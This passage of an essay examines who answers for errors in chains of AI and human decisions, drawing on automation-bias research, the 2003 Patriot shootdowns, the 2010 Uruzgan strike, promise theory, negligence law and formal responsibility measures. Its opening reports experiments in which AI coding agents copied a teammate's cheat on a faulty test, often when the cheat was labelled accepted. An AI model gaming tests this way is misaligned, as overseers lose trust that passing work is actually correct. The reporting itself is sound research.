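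Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw the cheat, nearly always labelled as rejected, still went on to cheat. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. A reviewer can therefore stop bad work from leaving the chain without stopping other agents in the chain from copying it. Timing also mattered when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was already recorded as accepted.

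Cheating also spread in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and put one persistent cheater in each network. No work carried an "accepted" label. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not always last.

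Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably partly right. An acceptance label may act as permission, and a teammate's code also shows how to pass a test that honest work cannot pass. The permission explanation has good support. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when a sentence told them that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when Vaid removed that sentence.

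The 94% may not hold for other chains. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and many of the follow-up experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Breaking a rule also differs from making an honest mistake, so an agent that copies a forbidden shortcut might not copy a misread photograph. But it would have just as little protection against the misreading if it took "accepted" to mean "correct".

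### How well people check machines

The arithmetic above depends on how many errors the final check catches. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without seeking or heeding evidence against it, lowers that number. It can produce errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow bad advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In their simulated flight task, people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. Some followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always right.

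*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on a military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right.

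People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is suggestive, but changing an answer is not an error in itself, since the advice was often right. People who got no practice rounds right switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with about 18% for those who got every round right, but people who are bad at a task have good reason to listen to others.

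Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. To look for errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When AI advice was wrong, their statistical model predicts that a cadet would switch to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and a civilian 18.2% of the time. The model takes account of age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. (They also report lower rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, which count rounds with correct advice as well.)

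This is encouraging for armies, but it does not establish that military training caused the difference. Cadets chose to take part, and they may have differed from the civilians in ways the model does not control for. The civilians also did the task in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Everyone in the study gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A reviewer at the drone firm who sees "intact" before looking at the photograph has no earlier judgement to defend, and may well do worse.

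Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time and civilians 45.1%. They treat this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to a more reliable program's. The figures look too high. They describe counting cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the cadets' total is 516 rounds, and they would have had only about 524 easier rounds with AI advice altogether. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI merely confirmed a correct answer, and keeping a correct answer is not a sign of aversion.

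The cadets responded to how the experimenters described the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when the AI or analyst was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% of the time when testing was described as still under way. The description had no bearing on how often the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-judged trust. Relying second-hand on testers they knew nothing about may be reasonable in a real army with honest testers, but it did not help the cadets in this experiment.

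A more reliable machine can also make its human checker less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more errors from automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the firm improves all five links from 98% to 99%. The share of reports that are wrong before checking falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. But if the reviewer becomes less watchful and catches only 30% of errors instead of 70%, the share of all reports that are wrong and pass review rises from 2.9% to 3.4%. These numbers are invented, and a real reviewer might not relax that much, but a firm that measures only the links would not notice that more wrong reports were passing review.

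### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radar to find incoming missiles and can fire at them largely automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003 when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

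The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the Tornado case in enough detail to follow each link. The Patriot computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) flying straight at the battery.

| Link | What others relied on it for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the Patriot computer | Telling missiles from aircraft | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
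| The Tornado's identification system | Sending a coded reply that showed it was friendly | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning |
| Battalion headquarters | Supplying codes and a wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method |
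| Airspace planners | Giving aircraft a safe route home | The procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |
| Patriot crew | Catching a false alarm | They had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on false alarms |

The Patriot computer treated the lack of a reply from the aircraft's transmitter as one sign of a hostile missile, so an undetected fault in the transmitter counted as evidence that the aircraft was a missile. The Tornado's crew could not correct this. They would have had to know about the failure to use the procedure for aircraft with failed identification equipment, and a ground check before take-off had found the equipment working.

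The Patriot crew was the final human check. The Ministry of Defence found that the army trained such crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, the head of the US Army's air defence branch worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". But this crew acted as it was trained to, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found that it had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. The automation bias was therefore at least as much a fault of the procedures as of the crew. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* likewise uses the Patriot as a case study of bias in organisational policy, and Ding (2024), in *Machine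 Failing*, examines an earlier stage, when armed forces buy and develop software.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, explained why trusting the system was so dangerous in this war. Its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a month when friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine real ones, making nearly a third of its alarms false. A crew could watch such a system correctly ignore thousands of friendly aircraft and still have good reason to doubt its next alarm.

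The Defense Science Board also found that people assumed air defence systems routinely shared data, although the necessary communication links did not exist. The main identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Crews in the field were relying on a component that other parts of the military knew was unreliable.

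Less is public about the F/A-18 shootdown. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the summary of the inquiry did not explain why the batteries made the mistake. Because the batteries had similar equipment watching the same sky, they could easily share an error, so their agreement was not strong confirmation. In the other case, the crew followed procedures and a friendly aircraft was still lost, so following them was not enough to prevent such a loss.

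More scepticism towards machines would not prevent every accident of this kind. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes a more recent misidentification, in which a US cruiser shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024.

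### The Uruzgan strike of 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, killing as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone had followed the vehicles for several hours. Its crew sat in Nevada, and a team of imagery screeners in Florida watched the same video. A special forces commander on the ground feared that the vehicles were bringing fighters to attack the unit and had to decide whether to strike. Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation.

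No one had all the information. The commander could not see the video and relied on the drone crew to describe it over the radio. The crew relied on specialist screeners to interpret the images and on the commander to explain what they might mean. The commander's unit had picked up enemy radio traffic that seemed to fit an approaching attack. The crew knew this and looked for weapons, and their reports of possible weapons then seemed to support the commander's fears. Each party could treat the other's view as independent evidence, although each had helped to shape it.

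The screeners came closest to breaking this circle when they reported seeing children. But they typed their observations into a chat system, and the crew passed them on by radio. Crew members openly doubted the report. When the ground team asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers, the crew answered that they were probably adolescents, and the ground team replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. By the end, the description that mattered was of a group of military-age men.

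The screeners had a serious weakness as a check on the crew because their corrections had to reach the commander through the crew. They might have caught most of the errors, but this would have helped only as far as the crew passed their findings on intact. A direct line to the commander would have removed that dependence, but the screeners' judgments still would not have been fully independent of the crew's, since both groups were watching the same blurred video.

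McHale criticised the drone crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting that deprived the commander of vital information. He also found that command posts supervising the operation had failed to give the commander evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles were not a threat. The helicopter crews acted on a judgement that had reached them through all these people. They stopped firing when they saw women among the survivors.

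## Whether the one who relies or the one who invites reliance should answer

On one view of cases such as the Uruzgan strike, whoever chooses to act on a report answers for what follows, because they could have declined to. Burgess defends this view for autonomous software. Moral philosophers and British judges have developed versions of the opposing view, that whoever invites others to act on a report answers for it, because they gave the assurance.

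### The downstream principle

Burgess's argument comes from Promise Theory, which dates from 2004 and grew out of software agents that manage data centres without central command. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), Burgess defines a promise as any signal of how an agent intends to behave, so even the shape of a door handle counts as one. The theory's basic rule is that an agent can promise only its own behaviour.

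A promise has an effect only if somebody accepts it. If the drone firm offers b₁ and the commander accepts b₂, the firm influences the commander only where the two overlap (b₁ ∩ b₂). For example, if the firm vouches only for the bridge's deck but the commander thinks it has vouched for the whole bridge, the overlap is the deck.

Burgess concludes that the receiver has the final power over the outcome because it can always refuse, and calls this the *downstream principle*. Burgess derives responsibility from this power. When a provider fails, "the downstream agent only has its own policy to blame", because it could have found a second provider or planned for the failure. On this view, it does not help to blame a newspaper for bad news or a chatbot for a bad answer. In a chain of AI agents, Burgess gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all.

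The argument assumes that acceptance is voluntary, that alternatives exist, and that the receiver can check what it receives. *Locality, Statefulness, and Causality in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) supports the last assumption by pointing out that the agent farthest downstream has the access and opportunity to notice and correct faults. These assumptions often hold for software. For example, a program that needs a weather forecast can query two services and drop whichever fails. They hold less often for a relief agency that has only one bridge and one report to rely on.

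The principle is hard on intermediaries because they answer both for what they rely on and for what they pass on. The drone firm is downstream of the classifier, so it answers for accepting the label. It also answers for its own report, even though the report depends on the classifier. According to *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026), a promise that depends on a helper still comes from the agent that makes it, and the recipient may not know that the helper exists.

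But the driver is farther down the chain than the agency and could have refused to drive, so the principle, taken literally, gives the injured driver final responsibility for the accident. The power to refuse shows only that the driver's choice was one of the causes. Blaming the driver also requires showing that the driver ought to have refused, and being last in the chain does not show that.

Burgess's best reply is that the principle concerns causal responsibility. Burgess treats moral responsibility as a separate human assessment, and accepts that negligence in making or accepting an offer might shift the balance of blame. With this concession, the principle no longer settles who should answer to the driver. It becomes good planning advice: everybody should prepare for the supplier to be wrong, because nobody can force the supplier to be right.

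### Assurance and invited trust

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from the duties people take on when they create expectations in others. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) outlines four principles. Under most of them, someone who has led another person to expect something may either warn that person in time or compensate them for their loss. Principle F, which explains promises, instead requires them to do what the other person expects.

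Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes its six conditions. In the bridge survey, they might apply to the firm's assurance that a member of staff will look at every photograph:

1. The firm voluntarily and intentionally leads the commander to expect this, unless the commander agrees to release it.
2. The firm knows that the commander wants to be assured.
3. The firm aims to give that assurance and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
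4. The commander knows that the firm has these beliefs and intentions.
5. The firm intends the commander to know, and knows that the commander does.
6. The commander knows this too.

The firm must then look at every photograph unless it has some special justification or the commander releases it from doing so. It owes this even if the commander has not yet acted on the assurance.

Lewinsohn argues that the conditions are too weak. Jacob, a student, calms his worried father by explaining why he has no wish to join the army, without promising anything. When his reasons change, he enlists. He seems to have met all six conditions, yet he does not seem to owe it to his father to stay out of the army. A commander who told the agency "we will inspect the bridge tomorrow, because our own convoy needs it" would be in a similar position if the convoy took another route. The commander might be free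 to cancel the inspection, but not to let the agency's truck set off without a warning. Scanlon's weaker duty to warn or compensate fits this case better than Principle F.

Another objection is that the theory is circular. The commander expects the firm to look at the photographs because the firm is obliged to, and the firm is obliged to because the commander expects it. *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (Encarnacion 2024) defends Scanlon against this charge but objects that the theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. An example would presumably be a firm with such a bad record that nobody believes it. It cannot assure anyone, so Principle F would leave it freer than a reputable firm. Friedrich and Southwood instead base the duty on the invitation to trust, which even an unreliable firm can issue. Someone who invites trust must not betray it if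 the other party accepts the invitation or at least does not reject it.

Friedrich and Southwood's account has almost the same structure as Promise Theory. In both, something passes from giver to receiver only if the giver offers it and the receiver accepts it. Burgess infers from the acceptance that the receiver is responsible, while Friedrich and Southwood infer that the giver has an obligation. So the structure of the exchange cannot settle which conclusion is right. That depends on what the giver assured the receiver of and what the receiver could have done about it.

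### Reasonable reliance in law

Courts have faced this problem when careless statements cause losses. The modern law of negligent misstatement comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which a credit reference passed through a short chain. An advertising business wanted to know whether a company called Easipower was financially sound. The business's bank telephoned Easipower's bank, received what sounded like a good reference and, as *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* recounts, passed it on almost immediately. Easipower then went into liquidation.

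The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a bank could owe a duty of care to a stranger who relied on its reference. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes a passage that extends the duty to people who let their information be passed on to someone they know, or should know, will rely on it. The advertising business that had relied on the reference for Easipower still lost, because Easipower's bank had given it "without responsibility".

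The law protects reliance only if it was reasonable. In *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), the UK Supreme Court required both that it was reasonable for the recipient to rely on the statement and that the speaker should reasonably have foreseen that the recipient would. In earlier cases that the court reviewed, judges considered whether the speaker claimed special skill, whether the speaker knew that the recipient would act without making inquiries, and whether the recipient should have used their own judgement or sought independent advice. When the answers favour the recipient, judges say that the speaker "assumed responsibility" for the statement. The duty is only to take care, so a careful speaker who turns out to be wrong has not broken it.

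These conditions also protect speakers from owing a duty to everyone who hears them. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses a misdated news story that spread through a search engine and that people relied on without checking. No one was legally liable for the financial losses, in part because American courts shield suppliers of information from claims that could create indeterminate liability. Here the law comes close to Burgess's view of newspapers. But the paper adds that if similar carelessness had caused widespread physical harm, enormous lawsuits would have followed, so a publisher of bridge reports could not count on the same protection.

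### If the agency could easily have checked

Suppose one of the agency's own workers photographed the bridge that morning, and the picture shows a hole in the deck. Nobody opens the file, and the agency sends the truck because the army's summary describes the bridge as open.

*Steel* is a close parallel. A borrower's solicitor mistakenly emailed the lender that the borrower was repaying its whole loan, although the borrower and lender had agreed on a partial repayment. The lender gave up its security over the borrower's remaining property without checking its own file, and eventually lost almost £370,000. The UK Supreme Court held that the solicitor owed the lender no duty, because the lender knew the terms of its own agreement and any prudent bank would have checked them.

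The downstream principle gives the right result here, but invited reliance can explain it too, because inviting someone to rely on a report doesn't entitle them to ignore what they already know.

Reliance can be reasonable even when the person relying could easily have checked the information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly suggested that a passenger could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada bot betrayal and negligent misrepresentation* reports the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that the correct policy was on a page the chatbot had linked to. The Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence and found the passenger's reliance reasonable.

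Both the passenger and the lender could have found the correct information with one click, but the lender had failed to check its own records. The passenger had asked the airline about the airline's policy and had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. The agency would therefore be in the passenger's position if the army had posted a correct warning on a different page, but in the lender's position if the warning was in the agency's own files.

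Courts can also divide a loss. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI harms, as 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) announced. The statement is not law, although Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted earlier ones. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the statement accepts that a user's own negligence can reduce the damages, and that a court is less likely to find a non-commercial user negligent than a commercial one. When both sides were careless, dividing the loss is more suitable than the all-or-nothing result in *Steel*.

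### If the agency could not have checked

Suppose the agency has no photograph, engineer or alternative route, and the people in the valley are running out of water. Then two of the three premises behind the downstream principle are false, and the agency's acceptance is voluntary only in a weak sense.

Burgess replies that guarantees are impossible, so a user must allow for failure. The agency might have sent a lightly loaded truck first, or asked the driver to stop and look before crossing. Such precautions limit the damage from a false report, and skipping them may be careless, but taking them doesn't make it any less careless to issue that report.

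Estates Gazette's *Smith v Eric S Bush (a firm)* describes how the House of Lords dealt with a similar argument. Jean Smith paid £36.89 for a valuation her mortgage lender required before she could buy a modest house. The valuer saw that the first-floor chimney breasts were gone but did not check whether anything still supported the chimneys above. About eighteen months after she bought the house, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof. The valuers argued that buyers should commission their own surveys. The judges answered that about 90% of buyers relied on the lender's valuation, that valuers knew this, and that many buyers could not afford to pay twice.

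The agency's case is stronger than Smith's, because she could have bought a second opinion and the agency could not. If the firm prepared its report carelessly, knowing that the commander would pass it to the agency, the firm should answer for the agency's loss. If everyone took reasonable care, no one has to pay merely for having invited reliance. The loss might then stay with the agency unless someone had promised to cover it.

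### If the supplier disclaimed accuracy

Suppose the classifier's terms of use state that its labels may be wrong and that the supplier accepts no responsibility for them. Burgess and the judges in *Hedley Byrne* would both give this great weight. For Burgess, terms and conditions transfer responsibility for safe use to the user, even one who agreed to them long ago with little thought, and leave the provider answerable only for serious bugs. In *Hedley Byrne*, Lord Reid said that a person whose skill others rely on can say nothing, answer with a clear qualification, or answer without one. Only someone who answers without a qualification accepts responsibility for answering carefully.

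The valuer's report in *Smith* also contained a disclaimer, printed in red, but it was ineffective. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business could exclude liability for negligent damage to property only if the exclusion was reasonable. According to Estates Gazette, Lord Griffiths listed four matters he thought a judge should always consider: whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether it was practicable for the recipient to get the advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could bear or insure against the loss.

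The supplier's disclaimer would probably succeed against the drone firm, which is a professional buyer, could have tested the classifier on flood photographs, and had an employee to look at the pictures. Most of Lord Griffiths's factors weigh against the disclaimer in the agency's case, although judging flood damage from the air is harder than looking at a chimney. The driver is better protected than either, because under the same Act no notice could exclude a business's liability for negligently causing personal injury.

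A disclaimer can also be lost along the chain. If the firm receives "intact, may be inaccurate" and reports "intact", it has taken Lord Reid's third course and made the statement its own. Lawyers describe a similar position on chatbots in their accounts of the taskforce's statement. Freshfields report that liability is more likely if an organisation adopts a chatbot's output or publishes it without adequate oversight. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* adds that liability may follow if the organisation represents the output as accurate, and recommends warning users about errors.

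A warning about a specific defect deserves more weight than a blanket disclaimer. The lender in *Smith* later offered buyers either a valuation without liability or a report with it. The valuers' own barrister agreed that the report involved no more work, yet it cost £100 more on a £20,000 house. So a blanket disclaimer may show only who is paying for the risk. The firm can better decide which labels to doubt if it is told they are "unreliable over muddy water" than if it is told only that they "may be inaccurate". A supplier that knows of a specific defect but publishes only a blanket disclaimer has not given the warning that would justify shifting responsibility to the user.

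### The soldier who was ordered to rely

Suppose instead that the truck belongs to the army. The commander orders a soldier to drive it across because the system has marked the bridge intact. The soldier did not choose the system, cannot inspect the supports, and faces punishment for refusing.

Burgess maintains that subordination rests on consent "even under threat of force", and that an agent with no alternative has, in the earlier paper's words, "promised away its own independence". On this account, the soldier accepted the risk by agreeing to follow orders. That is doubtful for a conscript, and even for a volunteer, agreeing to obey is different from judging that a particular label is sound. The account also fits poorly with Burgess's own definition, which ties causal responsibility to the freedom to obtain a service elsewhere, because the soldier has no such freedom.

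There is a better reply, which keeps the emphasis on choice. The commander chose to rely on the system and made that choice for the soldier as well. Responsibility then goes to the person who decided to rely, wherever that person stands in the chain. (Whether the commander made a reasonable mistake is a further matter.)

The soldier is also a difficult case for Scanlon's Principle F. A soldier who distrusts the system and crosses under orders has received no assurance, so the principle creates no duty. But someone who compels another person to take a risk surely owes at least as much care as someone who invites them to. Defenders of invited reliance therefore have to add a duty based on control. The soldier would keep a small responsibility, such as reporting a visible hole before driving into it.

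### A combined rule

The cases suggest a rule under which responsibility depends on how easily the relying party could check, what assurance it received and whether it was free to refuse. The relying party bears more responsibility if it could easily have checked. The party that gave the assurance bears more if the assurance covered the actual use. If someone took away the relying party's freedom to refuse, that person bears more.

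| Case | Power to check | Assurance | Freedom to refuse | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency ignores its own photograph | High | Army's summary | High | Agency |
| Agency is cut off, and the firm was careless | None | Army's summary, based on the firm's report | Low | Drone firm |
| Firm accepts a label despite a specific warning | High | None | High | Drone firm |
| Soldier crosses under orders | Very low | Possibly none | Almost none | Commander |

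Lord Griffiths's list is a partial model for this rule. Bargaining power resembles freedom to refuse, and another source of advice provides a way to check. His fourth factor, who can bear the loss, helps decide who should pay, but being rich or insured does not make a party blameworthy.

Burgess's downstream principle is simpler and more predictable than weighing each party's responsibility, because every party knows in advance that it must protect itself. Under a combined rule, the parties may learn their share of the responsibility only after an accident. They can reduce this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand who will check what and what the report can be used for.

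The party must also be able to check in practice, and a reviewer with two seconds for each photograph cannot. The rule also should not reward ignorance. If hiring an engineer increased the agency's responsibility, the agency would have a reason not to hire one. Responsibility should therefore depend on the checks that a party in the agency's position could reasonably have arranged, including any the agency chose not to arrange.

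## Measuring each link's share in an error

When several links fail at once, dividing the responsibility requires knowing how much each link contributed. The NESS test gives only a yes or no for each condition. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed measures that quantify each contribution, and others have built programs that search the record of a failed run for the step that went wrong.

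### When either fault was enough

The simplest test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose the survey uses two sensors, a camera on the drone and a sonar on a boat, and the commander opens the bridge if either one indicates that the bridge is sound. Both are wrong, and the truck falls into the river. The truck would still have fallen if only one sensor had been wrong, so by this test neither error caused the loss.

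Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by testing each cause under altered circumstances. In their example, Mr. B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone. But if five of the others had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for Mr. B would have been decisive. A voter's *degree of responsibility* for the result is

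1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that voter. Here k is 5, so each voter scores 1/6. If Mr. B had won 6–5, k would be 0 and each of the six would score 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

With the two sensors, correcting the sonar reading is the only change needed to make the loss depend on the camera. The camera's error therefore scores 1/2, and so does the sonar's.

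Now suppose there is no sonar, and the loss required three failures. The classifier marked the damaged bridge as intact, an analyst at the drone firm overlooked the damage, and the commander skipped a ground inspection that army rules required. Any one of them could have saved the truck by getting its part right, so k is 0 for all three and each scores 1. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a fixed total. A court could divide each by 3 to split the compensation equally, but "a third each" would not show that each party could have prevented the whole loss.

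The scores describe one past event and don't measure how risky a design is. If the commander opened the bridge only when both sensors agreed it was safe, fewer trucks would be lost, but each sensor's error would score 1 whenever a truck was lost. Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers apply the measure to successes instead. If three separate checks all catch the damage and any one would have stopped the truck, each scores 1/3 for the truck's safety. The truck would still be safe if two of those checks failed, whereas a check that scores 1 has no backup.

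The scores also depend on the model of the case, so two experts who agree on every fact could give a court different numbers. Suppose the camera's false report arrives at ten o'clock, the commander opens the bridge at once, and the sonar's false report arrives five minutes later. In a model that contains only the two reports and the loss, each report scores 1/2. In a model that also includes which report the commander acted on, the sonar scores 0 and the camera scores 1. But the camera's score drops back to 1/2 if this second model excludes, as unrealistic, a situation in which only the sonar report arrives and the commander ignores it. Chockler and Halpern work through a case with this structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle.

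Ordinary conditions can score as highly as errors. The truck's weight, for example, scores 1 if a lighter truck would have crossed safely. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses a refined definition of causality that takes account of what is normal, because this affects what people call a cause. A loaded truck on a road bridge is normal, so the refinement gives a reason to focus on the false label instead.

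### What each party believed

A party may contribute to a loss that it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the average of a party's degree of responsibility over all the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

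Suppose the drone firm passes on the label "intact" without looking at the photographs. The supplier has sent a warning that the classifier is unreliable over muddy water, but nobody at the firm has read it. These invented probabilities show how much the warning matters:

| Situation | Firm's responsibility for a loss | Probability, in the firm's view | Probability, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
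| The label is right | 0 | 95% | 70% |
| The label is wrong, and the sonar is right | 1 | 4% | 24% |
| The label is wrong, and so is the sonar | 1/2 | 1% | 6% |
| **Degree of blame** | | **0.045** | **0.27** |

The firm's degree of blame is 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.045, when calculated from its own beliefs, and six times as high when calculated from the beliefs it should have had. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it endangers patients with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs, but high if the danger is well documented and the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The formula does not specify which beliefs to use. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have used what a person believed beforehand, should have believed, or believes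 afterwards.

The degree of blame is also the same whether the truck crosses safely or is lost when the bridge collapses, because it depends only on beliefs held before the firm acted.

### How much a human reviewer contributes

System designers usually want to know how much a person will contribute over many decisions, most of which have not happened yet. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that the 1/(k + 1) measure is unsuitable for this, because it applies to a known set of actions with a known outcome. (They later developed measures for single past events as well, in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023).) Their model defines the human share of causal responsibility as

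Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

Y is the automated system's output and Z is the action finally taken. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before the output is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The human share is 0 if the output completely determines the action and 1 if the output gives no information about it.

For example, suppose a classifier marks half of all bridges intact and half damaged. An analyst has the final say and overturns 5% of the labels of each kind. Half of the final reports are still "intact", so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the label, the remaining uncertainty is

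−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

and the analyst's share is about 29%. An analyst who overturned 1% of the labels would have a share of about 8%, and one who overturned 20% would have about 72%.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a human operator who makes the final decision. In their example, the operator's share drops below 20% when the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and it is close to 0 when the system is more than three times as good. They assume that the operator knows how good the system is, makes the best possible use of it, and considers the same errors serious. An operator who weighs the errors very differently has reason to overrule the system more often, which raises the operator's share. Without time pressure, the operator's share is the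 same whether the operator has to approve each attack or only has the power to stop it.

A person who approves an accurate system's outputs may therefore change almost nothing, even if no attack can proceed without that person's approval. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a "human in the loop" does not guarantee meaningful control and can expose people to legal liability for outcomes they barely affected.

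The measure counts any influence that does not come from the system, whether good or bad, so it can give odd results. An analyst who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. One who always reported the opposite of the label would have a share of 0%, because the label would still determine every report. An analyst who examined every photograph carefully but agreed with the classifier each time would also have a share of 0%.

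An average can also hide the rare case in which the human matters most. Suppose the analyst with the 8% share approves a false label, and a truck is lost. If overturning that label would have saved the truck, the analyst's degree of responsibility for this loss is 1. The 8% is still correct, because it measures the analyst's average influence on the reports rather than what the analyst could have done in this case.

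### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model's predictions on 60 students in a simulated factory. The students saw items as rectangles and had to decide whether each was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller. A red or green square showed an automated system's judgement. For half of the students the two kinds of item differed clearly in height, and for the other half they overlapped much more. Each student worked with both an accurate system and a less accurate one, then rated statements about how much they had relied on the system. Higher ratings in the last column mean that students felt they had contributed more themselves.

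| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used two accurate systems. One weighed errors the same way the students' pay did, and the other raised the alarm far more readily. With the first system, the model predicted that the students' share would be 12%, and the measured share was 43%. With the second, the predicted share was 73% and the measured share was 85%. As the model predicted, the students took over more of the work from the system whose priorities differed from theirs.

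Across the six conditions, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and measured shares and 0.94 between measured and felt contributions. This is good evidence that the model gets the order of the conditions right. But it rests on six averages from engineering students and their classmates, and a correlation can be high even when the predictions are far too low. When students with low ability used the accurate system, their measured share was nearly four times the prediction. They overestimated themselves and would have made better decisions by simply following the coloured square, so a large human share is not always desirable.

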